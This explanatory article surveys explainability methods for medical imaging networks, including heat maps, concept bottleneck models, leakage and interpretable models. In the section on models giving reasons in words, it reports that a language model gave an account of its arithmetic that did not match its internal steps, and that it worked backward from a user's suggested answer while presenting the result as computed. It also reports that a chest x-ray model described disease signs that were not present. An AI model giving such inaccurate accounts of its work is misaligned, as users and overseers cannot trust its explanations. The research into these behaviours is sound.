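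*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) compared GradCAM with LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. All three were applied to one network, which sorted chest x-rays into five conditions and "healthy". The pixels that the three methods ranked most important overlapped very little. On 921 x-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease, all three often missed the boxes. A radiologist with over ten years of experience rated the maps for 40 x-rays with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most maps got 0, and the radiologist noted that they frequently highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

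These ratings measure how plausible a map looks. A map that highlights the corner of an x-ray looks implausible to a radiologist, but it may be accurate if the network uses the hospital's marker, as some of the COVID-19 detectors did. A low rating can therefore mean that the map is inaccurate or that the network uses the wrong indicators.

The disagreement between the methods is harder to justify, since all three maps describe the same network. Even so, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which map is wrong. GradCAM measures the effect of a tiny change, while LIME and SHAP remove whole regions. A network can respond to one kind of change and not the other, as in the earlier example of the large bone spur.

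### A list of signs beside the diagnosis

Developers can avoid the vagueness of heat maps by training a network to output named signs along with the diagnosis. In the simplest design, both outputs read the same activations:

```
                          ┌─→ grade:       ŷ = w · h
x-ray x ─→ activations h ─┤
                          └─→ spur score:  ĉ = v · h
```

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

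L(ŷ, y) + λ L(ĉ, c)

where y is the radiologists' grade, c is their spur score and λ sets how much the spur score counts. The second term rewards the network for scoring spurs correctly, so its shared layers will come to encode them. Neither term rewards a grade that depends on spurs.

The diagram has no arrow from the spur score to the grade. Suppose a radiologist notices that the network has scored a shadow as a spur and corrects the score from 3 to 0. The grade stays the same, because the network computes it from h, not from ĉ.

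This would be true even of a network that does use spurs. Suppose the first activation tracks the spur, the second tracks the narrowing, and a knee has activations of (3, 1). Two networks both compute the spur score with v = (1, 0) but weight the activations differently to compute the grade.

| Grade weights w | Spur score | Grade | Grade after correcting the spur score | Grade after removing the spur from the x-ray |
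|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

For the original knee, both networks output a large spur and grade 3, but only the second uses the spur. Only changing the x-ray or the activations reveals this difference. The accuracy of the spur scores would not reveal it, because accuracy, like a successful probe, is evidence only that the network encodes spurs. Unlike fitting a probe, however, training a second output changes the shared layers and can put information there that the diagnosis alone would not have required.

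A concept bottleneck model computes the diagnosis from its indicators alone, but those indicators may not measure what their names suggest. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that if a bottleneck on top of an existing network has enough units, a final linear layer can reproduce the network's predictions even when the units are random mixtures of the network's activations.

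### Sentences trained to justify a diagnosis

A written justification can sound more like a doctor's reasoning than a list of scores does. *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks* (Spinks and Moens, 2019) describes a system that takes a chest x-ray and writes a diagnosis followed by a justification, such as "cardiomegaly: heart size slightly elevated". The system had only two possible diagnoses, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and normal.

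The system was trained in three stages. First, a text network learned to compress a diagnosis and the radiologist's findings into 300 numbers and to turn these numbers back into words. Next, an image generator learned to draw a matching x-ray from the 300 numbers and another 100 random numbers that accounted for visual detail. Finally, a convolutional network learned to compute all 400 numbers from an x-ray. For a new x-ray, the convolutional network computes these numbers and the text network converts the first 300 into words.

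The loss for the final stage was

L = log₁₀(epoch + 1) · L_diagnosis + L_image + L_text

An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the weight of the diagnosis is 0.3 at epoch 1 and grows to 2 at epoch 99. L_diagnosis penalises wrong diagnoses. L_image is the difference between the x-ray and the copy that the generator makes from the 400 numbers. L_text is the error in recovering the 300 text numbers from a generated x-ray.

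This loss rewards correct diagnoses and a close match between x-rays and texts. Rewarding the match favors networks that encode how large the heart looks, so the sentences they produce may well describe the x-ray correctly. But no term in the loss measures whether a sentence describes what determined the diagnosis.

The text network also writes the diagnosis before the justification, so the justification depends on the diagnosis. In the radiologists' reports, remarks about the size of the heart go with "cardiomegaly". A system that had recognised a pacemaker, which is more common in patients with heart disease, could therefore write "cardiomegaly" and then remark on heart size, even if it had not used heart size to make the diagnosis.

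Three clinicians compared the new system's explanations with heat maps from an ordinary network. Each method supplied the explanations for 150 x-rays. The new system's explanations included a generated x-ray showing how the patient's x-ray might look with the other diagnosis.

| Question | Text and generated x-ray | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence help explain the diagnosis? (1 to 4) | 2.39 | 1.31 |
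| Does the network seem to understand which parts of the x-ray matter? (1 to 4) | 2.45 | 1.81 |
| Do you agree with the diagnosis? (share of yes) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The clinicians clearly preferred the new explanations, although 2.39 is still just below the middle of the scale. They also rated the new system higher on understanding the x-rays, even though the two networks were about equally accurate, at 91% and 92%. Always answering "normal" would have been right about 84% of the time. Spinks and Moens suspect that the clinicians rated the new system's understanding higher at least partly because it justified its answers better.

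None of the questions measured faithfulness. The generated x-rays come somewhat closer to testing it. The system makes each one by adjusting the 400 numbers until they decode to the other diagnosis, while keeping the picture as similar as possible. But the adjustment starts after the network has converted the patient's x-ray into numbers, so it cannot show which part of the x-ray produced them. To find that out, the researchers would have had to change the size of the heart in the x-ray and check whether the diagnosis and the sentence both changed.

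### Models that give their reasons in words

Large multimodal models can write a justification for almost any answer. Rafferty and colleagues asked CXR-LLaVA, a model specialised in chest x-rays, two differently worded questions about the same healthy x-ray. When they asked whether any features indicated lung cancer, the model typically found none, but when they asked which features indicated lung cancer, it often described signs of disease that were not there.

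The model's reports also mentioned only about 42% of the findings in the radiologists' own reports. In one x-ray with a visible mass at the root of the lung, the model described the lungs as clear and suggested a collapsed lung instead. Current general-purpose models are much more capable than CXR-LLaVA, so these error rates are weak evidence about them. But a more capable model may also write more convincing reasons. Visual concept ranking looks for concepts in a model's activations and does not check whether the model's stated reasons reflect how it made its decision.

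Researchers at Anthropic made such a check possible for a few answers by tracing the steps inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They published the results in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a research website. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method breaks the activations into features that people can often name. It then estimates how strongly each feature promotes other features and the final answer. They checked the resulting diagram by suppressing groups of features and observing what changed.

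In one example, the researchers had a model add 36 and 59. The model worked out in parallel that the result was somewhere near 92 and that it ended in 5, because 6 + 9 does, and combined the two into 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how people learn to add at school, but it is not what the researchers found inside the model. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training texts, while it learned to add by whatever internal steps led to correct predictions.

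The same model's written reasoning could be faithful on one problem but not on another. To calculate the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would take the root of 64, and internally it did. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model could not calculate this cosine and instead divided 4 by 5, then presented the answer, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other results, the model changed its written steps to reach them. In the square-root problem, a different suggestion did not change the result.

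Their medical example went better. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

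The description did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Features for disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. The answer therefore depended on an internal representation of preeclampsia, as the written explanation implied.

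This is much stronger evidence than a convincing explanation alone, but it comes from a single textbook case, and the researchers stress that their diagram is incomplete. The model was also given the symptoms in words, so it did not have to find them in an image.

A second case was less clear, because the model's written reasons accounted for only part of what the researchers could trace. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and listed those symptoms among its reasons. The swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, which helped produce the suggestion. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promoted it, and the listed symptoms activated those features weakly at most.

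### How to measure faithfulness

Few hospitals could trace a model's internal steps for every diagnosis. A simpler approach is to treat an explanation as a prediction about what happens when the evidence changes. If E is the evidence that the explanation names, researchers can remove it from the input x or remove everything else:

loss from removing E = f(x) − f(x without E)

loss from keeping only E = f(x) − f(E alone)

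If the explanation is faithful and complete, the first number should be large and the second close to zero. But sometimes only one of them is as expected. Suppose a patient has signs a and b, the network outputs 1 for "sick" and 0 for "healthy", and the explanation names only a.

| The network's rule | Loss from removing a | Loss from keeping only a |
|---|---|---|
| Sick if a or b | 0 | 0 |
| Sick if a and b | 1 | 1 |

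If a network makes a diagnosis when either indicator a or indicator b is present, removing a from a case that has both has no effect, which could suggest that the network ignores a. Keeping only a shows that it is enough for the diagnosis. If the network requires both indicators, removing a changes the diagnosis, but keeping only a is not enough to produce it. Researchers who report only the effect of removing indicators would therefore rank the same explanation differently from researchers who report only the effect of keeping them.

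"Removing" an indicator from an image usually means painting over an area. As described earlier, the network may respond to the paint, and several indicators can disappear at once.

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, used this approach to measure faithfulness separately for different signs. They selected 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections, and divided each into about seven patches. They made 50 altered versions of each photograph by blacking out different combinations of patches. They then recorded how two systems rated the presence of lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The systems were Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images.

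They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a structure they hid and how much the system's rating of it changed. The table shows the lowest and highest average for the four collections.

| Sign | Qwen2.5-VL | MedSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Lesions | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Optic disc | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.49 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the correlation was statistically significant for vessels in all four collections, but not for lesions or the optic disc in any of them. A single faithfulness score for the whole model would have hidden this difference. A doctor looking for signs of diabetes would care most about the lesions.

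Part of the difference may come from the size of the structures. Blood vessels run across most of the retina, so hiding more of them nearly always hides more of the photograph. A model whose confidence fell just because the picture got darker would seem faithful about vessels. The experiment also tested only whether a system's statement about vessels depends on the vessels in the image. It involved no diagnosis, so a model could pass without using the vessels to decide whether the patient is ill.

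Mollapour and colleagues also stamped a date on the photographs to see whether irrelevant marks changed the explanations. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations for lesions had done poorly on faithfulness, but they barely changed, with an overlap of 0.98 to 1.00 between the original and stamped versions. A model that makes little use of the image can easily give stable explanations, since one that reported a lesion in every retina would never change its answer.

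## Does training on the indicators make a network use them?

If a network lists signs beside its diagnosis, the diagnosis need not depend on the list. A concept bottleneck model removes this gap by computing the diagnosis from the list:

```
x-ray x ─→ first stage g ─→ indicator scores ĉ ─→ second stage f ─→ grade ŷ
```

The first stage turns the image into one score for each indicator, and the second computes the label from these scores alone, so ŷ = f(g(x)). If a radiologist corrects the spur score, the grade can change.

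This design makes the grade depend on a number called "spur", but the network uses spurs only if that number depends on the spur in the x-ray. The design does not ensure this, so whether it happens depends on the training.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by giving one of its layers exactly as many units as there are indicators. They compared three ways of training it. In independent training, the first stage learns to predict the experts' scores from images, and the second separately learns to predict the label from the experts' scores. In sequential training, the second stage learns from the scores that the finished first stage predicts, so it can adapt to that stage's errors. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

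Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

where cᵢⱼ is the experts' score for indicator j in image i. The first term measures the error in the label and the second the errors in the indicators. The weight λ sets how much the indicators count. With λ near 0, this is label-only training, and the units in the bottleneck have the indicators' names but no reason to match them. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training.

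The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but the label-only network was somewhat more accurate on birds. The knee bottleneck models also needed less data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays graded as well as the label-only network trained on all of them.

Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a much simpler case, in which linear regression replaces both stages. Let d be the number of input values and k the number of indicators, and let σ_Y² and σ_C² be the amounts of noise in the labels and in the indicators. With very many training examples, the avoidable error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of ordinary regression, is at most

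( (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

With 10 indicators, 1,000 input values and labels nine times as noisy as the indicators, this comes to 0.11. Indicators therefore help most when they are few and experts score them more reliably than the label.

### Correcting a score by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the model's scores. They replaced the predicted scores with the recorded ones, one indicator at a time in a fixed order, and recalculated the grade each time. Correcting two of the ten indicators reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulated radiologist never made a mistake, so a real one might reduce the error less.

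The independent model had the lowest error once all ten scores were correct, because its second stage had learned from correct scores. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two. Corrections helped less when the second stage computed the grade with a linear formula instead of a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

One joint model, trained with λ = 0.01, graded knees slightly worse when it was given the true indicators in place of its own scores. This happened because its second stage had learned to use scores that did not match the signs they were named after. A model like this still has a bottleneck, and its grade still depends on the "spur" score, but that score does not measure spurs.

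### Birds on the wrong background

Training on indicators can also weaken a shortcut. To test this, Koh and colleagues built a data set called TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using a different kind of background for each of the 200 species. All robins might appear against the sky, for example. For the test images, they reshuffled the backgrounds among the species, so robins might stand on a grassy plain.

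The label-only network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottleneck models each misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential one misidentified 49.6%.

In training, the background perfectly predicted the species. It was much harder to use for predicting an attribute such as black wings, which many species share. If 40 species have black wings, a network that relied on backgrounds would have to learn 40 kinds of background, which is probably harder than learning to recognise black wings.

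The scanner marker from the earlier example shows the same effect. The marker matched the diagnosis in 95% of patients and the true sign matched it in 90%, so the marker was the better cue. If the network has to predict the sign instead, the marker matches the target in only 86% of patients. The sign matches it in all of them, provided it is visible and correctly labelled, so the sign becomes the best cue.

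The protection is incomplete, since the bottleneck models still got almost half of the birds wrong. They may still have relied partly on the backgrounds, or the cut-out birds may have been harder to recognise. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the indicators and on how the new images differ from the old ones. An indicator found in only one species would be as closely tied to a background as the species itself.

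### How a score can carry more than its indicator

A bottleneck is supposed to pass only the indicators to the second stage. But a score such as 0.4 can contain more information than "present" or "absent", and the second stage can use that extra information, a problem researchers call leakage.

Suppose again that a patient is sick if sign a or sign b is present, and that all four combinations are equally common. The developers have recorded only sign a, so the bottleneck has a single unit.

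| Signs present | Diagnosis | True value of a | Predicted score for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Healthy | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only b | Sick | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only a | Sick | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both | Sick | 1 | 0.9 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "present", the model is right about sign a in every patient. A diagnosis based only on the true value of a can be correct for at most 75% of the patients. But the second stage can diagnose all of them correctly by classifying patients as sick whenever the score is above 0.25, because the score also contains information about sign b.

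*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information about the label that the predicted scores add to the true indicators:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the example this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. If a doctor sees the score of 0.4, checks the image, and correctly changes it to 0, the diagnosis wrongly switches from "sick" to "healthy". The true indicators similarly made the knee model with λ = 0.01 worse.

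Joint training favours this arrangement. With squared errors, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.4 for patients who have only b adds 0.15λ to the loss per patient. If these patients had the same score as healthy ones, the second stage could do no better than output 0.5 for both, with a squared error of 0.25 each. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 3.3. A higher λ pushes the two scores closer together, but a sufficiently sensitive second stage could still separate 0.10 from 0.15.

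In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same "a or b" rule with both signs recorded. Even then, with λ = 1, the scores for the first sign varied with the second sign and the label. With λ = 0.01, they followed the label more closely than the first sign. The paper also describes how leakage might affect a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using indicators such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the indicators, so the score for aggressiveness may carry clues about spread as well. If a doctor corrected that score, the recommendation would then change for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.

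In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models on the knee data with only one of the ten signs at a time, and compared them with a second stage that received the radiologists' scores directly. The table gives the error in the grade.

| Model | With one sign (lowest to highest) | With all ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
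| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' scores | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single sign graded knees almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than the true score for that sign allows. The model's score for the sign must have carried other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same λ as Koh and colleagues' main knee model, so the problem is not limited to extreme settings. With all ten signs, though, the radiologists' scores gave an error of only 0.16, so most of the models' remaining error came from misjudging the signs.

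### Leakage without joint training

Even when the first stage is trained without the label, as in independent and sequential training, its scores can carry information about the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a first stage to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A second stage then used only the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones, and it was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

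The score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". For example, if a 9 scores slightly higher than a 0, the score helps separate an odd digit from an even one, although both are clearly not 4s. Any continuous score preserves some of the variation among images in this way.

Missing indicators make the problem worse. In another experiment, a case was positive if at least two of three independent signs were present, but only two of the signs were in the bottleneck. The third sign decided the answer only when the other two disagreed. A network given the true values of those two signs had an AUC of 0.875, whereas the joint bottleneck model reached 0.999. Either of the joint model's two scores alone predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare unit to represent the missing sign, but it did not reliably do so,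 and the named scores remained mixed.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on would stop the leak in the table above, but it may not stop every leak. Parisini and colleagues regard independently trained models with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no indicators captured more about images of digits than one might expect, because crude answers can together narrow down what an image shows.

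Low leakage does not show that a model uses its indicators, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the extra information about the label that the predicted indicators carried compared with the true ones. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs that represent each indicator by several numbers scored about 0.10. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its indicators.

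### Which part of the image determines the score?

Even a score without leakage could come from the wrong part of the image. An expert's label for "spur" records whether there is a spur but not which pixels show it. The first stage could therefore learn to predict the spur from other pixels, just as a network trained on diagnoses could with the disease.

Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for individual indicators in the bird models. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour did not highlight the leg. This was true of independent as well as joint models. They concluded that the indicators did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but conceded that such maps may be poorly suited to bottleneck models. One of their main methods was integrated gradients, whose maps can trace an object even in a network with random weights.

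A test that changes the image gives firmer evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raman and others covered the part of an image that showed an indicator. The models still produced values for indicators that were completely hidden. These values must have come from the rest of the image, just as someone who recognises a crow could report black wings without seeing them.

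The bird data encourage this kind of inference because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to the labels rather than the models. They generated images of three playing cards, using the cards as the indicators and the type of poker hand as the class to predict. When the cards appeared in many different combinations, usually 70% to 80% of the positive relevance in a card's heat map fell on that card. The share was 30% to 40% in a network trained only on the type of hand.

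They then gave each type of hand a fixed set of three cards. The models identified the cards with 99.99% accuracy, but most of the heat maps no longer highlighted the right card. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so a model could recognise all three from any of them. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was among the few cards that the heat maps still highlighted correctly.

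Chest x-rays gave a weaker result. Furby and colleagues trained models on 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, using labels software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The relevance maps differed from one finding to another and often overlapped the areas radiologists had outlined, but the average share of relevance inside the outlines never exceeded 40%. When the researchers kept only x-rays with the most common combinations of findings, the maps highlighted much the same areas for every finding.

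Accurate labels and varied combinations of indicators therefore seem to help a network use them, though this evidence also comes from heat maps. With real diseases, there may not be many patients who have only one of two signs that usually occur together.

### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

Training a bottleneck model in the usual way requires expert scores for thousands of images. Post-hoc bottleneck models avoid this by adding a small layer to a finished network without changing the network itself. The layer converts the network's activations into indicator scores, and a new classifier computes the label from those scores. The added layer learns either from a separate collection of labelled images or from labels supplied by a vision-language model.

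Developers usually judge such models by how accurately they predict the label. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues showed in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026) that this measure is nearly useless for judging the indicators. They filled the added layer with random numbers, so that its units meant nothing. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random units and approached that of the original network. Models with real indicator names did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

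This fits the earlier point that a final layer can undo random mixtures of activations and reproduce the original network's predictions. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random mixtures are normally enough.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether the indicators were right on computer-generated images of single shapes, where they knew the true shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that converts correct indicators into the correct label. The fixed rule should also work if the indicators match their names.

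| Source of the indicator labels | Correct indicators | Correct labels, trained classifier | Correct labels, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

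CLIP matches images with text, and Grounding DINO finds objects that a text describes. With Grounding DINO's labels, the trained classifier was always right, while the fixed rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. The classifier had evidently learned what the scores stood for, even though their names were wrong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measures that do not use the final label's accuracy. If the indicator labels come from other images, developers can train a classifier to tell those images from the ones in the real task. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance between the two collections is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. This distance correlated at over 0.9 with the actual errors in the indicators, and developers can calculate it without indicator labels for the real task.

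If a model supplies the labels, developers can check a sample for accuracy and measure whether the errors correlate with the network's activations. Random errors largely cancel out in training, as the third row of the table shows, but the added layer learns systematic ones. For example, if the model reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the layer will learn to detect water. But the correlation is a rough guide at best. It was slightly lower for Grounding DINO than for CLIP, yet Grounding DINO's labels produced by far the worst result with the fixed rule.

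### Marking the evidence in mammograms

Another approach is to tell the network where the evidence is. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, built IAIA-BL, a system that classifies breast lumps by their edges. A spiculated edge, with fine lines radiating outwards, suggests cancer, while a sharp, smooth edge suggests a benign lump.

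IAIA-BL compares each patch of a new mammogram with 11 prototypes, which are the activations of typical patches from the training images. The similarities determine a score for each of three types of edge, and a simple formula turns these into a score for cancer:

cancer score = −16 × smooth − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

The researchers trained this formula last, without adjusting the earlier layers, so that the cancer labels could not influence the edge scores.

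For 30 training images, a radiologist had marked exactly which parts of the edge were relevant. Let A be the map of similarities between an image and a prototype for the correct type of edge, and let m be 1 at every pixel outside the marked area and 0 inside it. An additional term in the loss,

‖ m ⊙ A ‖

multiplies the two pixel by pixel and so penalises similarity outside the marked area. For most other images, the penalty applied to everything outside the lump.

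In IAIA-BL, 94% of the most strongly activated area lay within the lump, compared with 51% for an earlier prototype network without the penalty and 45% to 53% for heat maps from an ordinary network. The share on the relevant part of the edge was 41% for IAIA-BL and 21% to 24% for the others. IAIA-BL classified edges about as well as the ordinary network, with an AUC of 0.951 compared with 0.947. For cancer, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a network trained only on that label, but the test set was too small for this difference to mean much.

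These results show that the penalty worked as designed. They are weaker evidence about what the system uses, because each cell of a deep network's activation map also receives input from a much larger area than the one it covers. Altering the tissue around a lump and checking whether the edge scores change would be a more direct test. The researchers also excluded more than half of the lumps in their data, mostly because other tissue obscured the edges, but a radiologist would still have to assess those lumps.

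### Suppressing the chest drain

Besides marking the evidence a network should use, developers can try to stop it from using a particular shortcut, such as the chest drain in x-rays of a collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) created an extreme version of this problem. Of the 1,152 training x-rays, half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

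The researchers left an existing x-ray encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. The test set had 25 patients for each combination of lung (collapsed or not) and drain (present or not), and the researchers reported accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst. That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary label-only training and 56.0% when drains were equally common in training patients with and without a collapsed lung.

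They then kept the misleading training data but penalised the classifier for relying on the drain. They first needed the direction in the activations that represents a drain, which they calculated as the difference between the average activations of x-rays with and without one. If v is this direction and w holds the classifier's weights, the simplest version of the penalty is proportional to

(w · v)²

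The penalty is zero when moving the activations along the direction v does not change the output. The encoder still encodes the drain, but the classifier no longer uses that direction. Training with this penalty closed most of the gap to training on balanced data.

Fel and colleagues also tried to find the shortcut automatically. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 12,288 features and selected the 120 that best separated x-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A language model was given what each feature highlighted and rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. It identified drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders without instructions to look for drains. Penalising multiple directions based on these features matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases.

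The search depended on drain labels more than this suggests. The researchers calculated the directions from 600 x-rays that they had balanced using such labels, and they chose their settings by accuracy on groups defined by drains. In a test group of 25, one patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points, and 56% is close to guessing. The classifier depended less on drains than before, but it was still poor at recognising a collapsed lung in its worst group.

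### What the labels cost

Most of these methods need experts to label the signs of a disease as well as the disease itself. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, describe expert scores for the signs of lung cancer as expensive and time-consuming to obtain. Developers need these scores only for training, since the finished model predicts the signs itself. Koh and colleagues say that the extra cost may be small when a doctor has to examine the image anyway, and that the savings may offset it if the model then needs fewer images.

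Experts also disagree about how to describe what they see. In studies that Barnett and colleagues cite, radiologists' agreement on descriptions of breast lumps ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Brocki and Chung averaged the scores of up to four radiologists for each nodule. This reduces random variation, but if two radiologists consider an edge sharp and two consider it blurred, the average is an intermediate sharpness that none of them reported.

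The list of indicators may also be incomplete. Brocki and Chung added 107 computed measurements of a nodule's shape, brightness and texture to a list of eight signs. Their best model classified 89.7% of nodules correctly, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. Every measurement has an exact definition, but many would mean little to a doctor. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a connection from the image to the label that bypasses the indicators. They warn that this connection may also carry information about the indicators, in which case correcting a score would no longer remove its whole effect.

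*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models with incomplete lists of indicators need some leakage, and that it can be harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes adding a term to the loss that measures the error in the label when the true indicators replace the predicted ones. This rewards a model for responding correctly to corrections while letting it use other information. In a test on the bird photographs with only 22 indicators, a model with 500 additional, unnamed activations identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models predicted the indicators about equally well, and correcting the indicators still improved the first model's answers.

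For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same indicators, about as many as in two copies of the leak-free model trained with different random seeds. So the leaky model does seem to use the indicators. But the five largest weights show little about the combined effect of 500 others, and the 26-point difference in accuracy must come largely from information outside the list. That information could be a real feature that nobody recorded, such as the shape of a bird's tail, or a shortcut, such as a scanner's marker on a hospital image. A doctor who reads the 22 named scores could not tell which kind the other 500 contain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

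## Should a diagnostic network have to use the indicators that people use?

If a hospital accepted only networks that diagnose from a fixed list of signs, it would keep out some shortcuts, but it would also give up every real sign that doctors have not noticed yet. It could instead require only that people can see which cues a network uses, whether or not doctors already know them. Or it could require only evidence that the diagnoses are right and help patients, regardless of the cues.

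### Models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can follow, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An added explanation is a second, simpler model of the first. It can't match the first exactly, because then it could replace it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor reading one explanation can't tell whether it is for one of those cases. Even if the two always agreed, the explanation might not show which variables the model uses. In American crime data, for example, age and criminal record correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could predict the output of a model that uses only age and criminal record.

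Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements in a table, simple and complex models often do about equally well. Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest in one Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 facts about each person. Matching the accuracy of black boxes is harder with images, but Rudin gives the example of a network that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which was about as accurate as the black boxes it was derived from. IAIA-BL later applied this approach to mammograms. The bottleneck models described earlier, however, kept their accuracy on images of knees but not of birds.

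There is also a general argument for expecting such models to exist. Let f* be the most accurate model and ε a small loss of accuracy that a hospital would accept. Rudin calls the collection of all models f with

error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

the Rashomon set. Because training data are finite, this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably includes some models that people can follow. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in the same abundance, since ordinary tests don't reveal which of the many good models training has produced. Rudin's argument remains a conjecture, and it is less convincing for x-rays than for tables. A set could contain millions of networks that process pixels in different ways and not one that a radiologist could follow.

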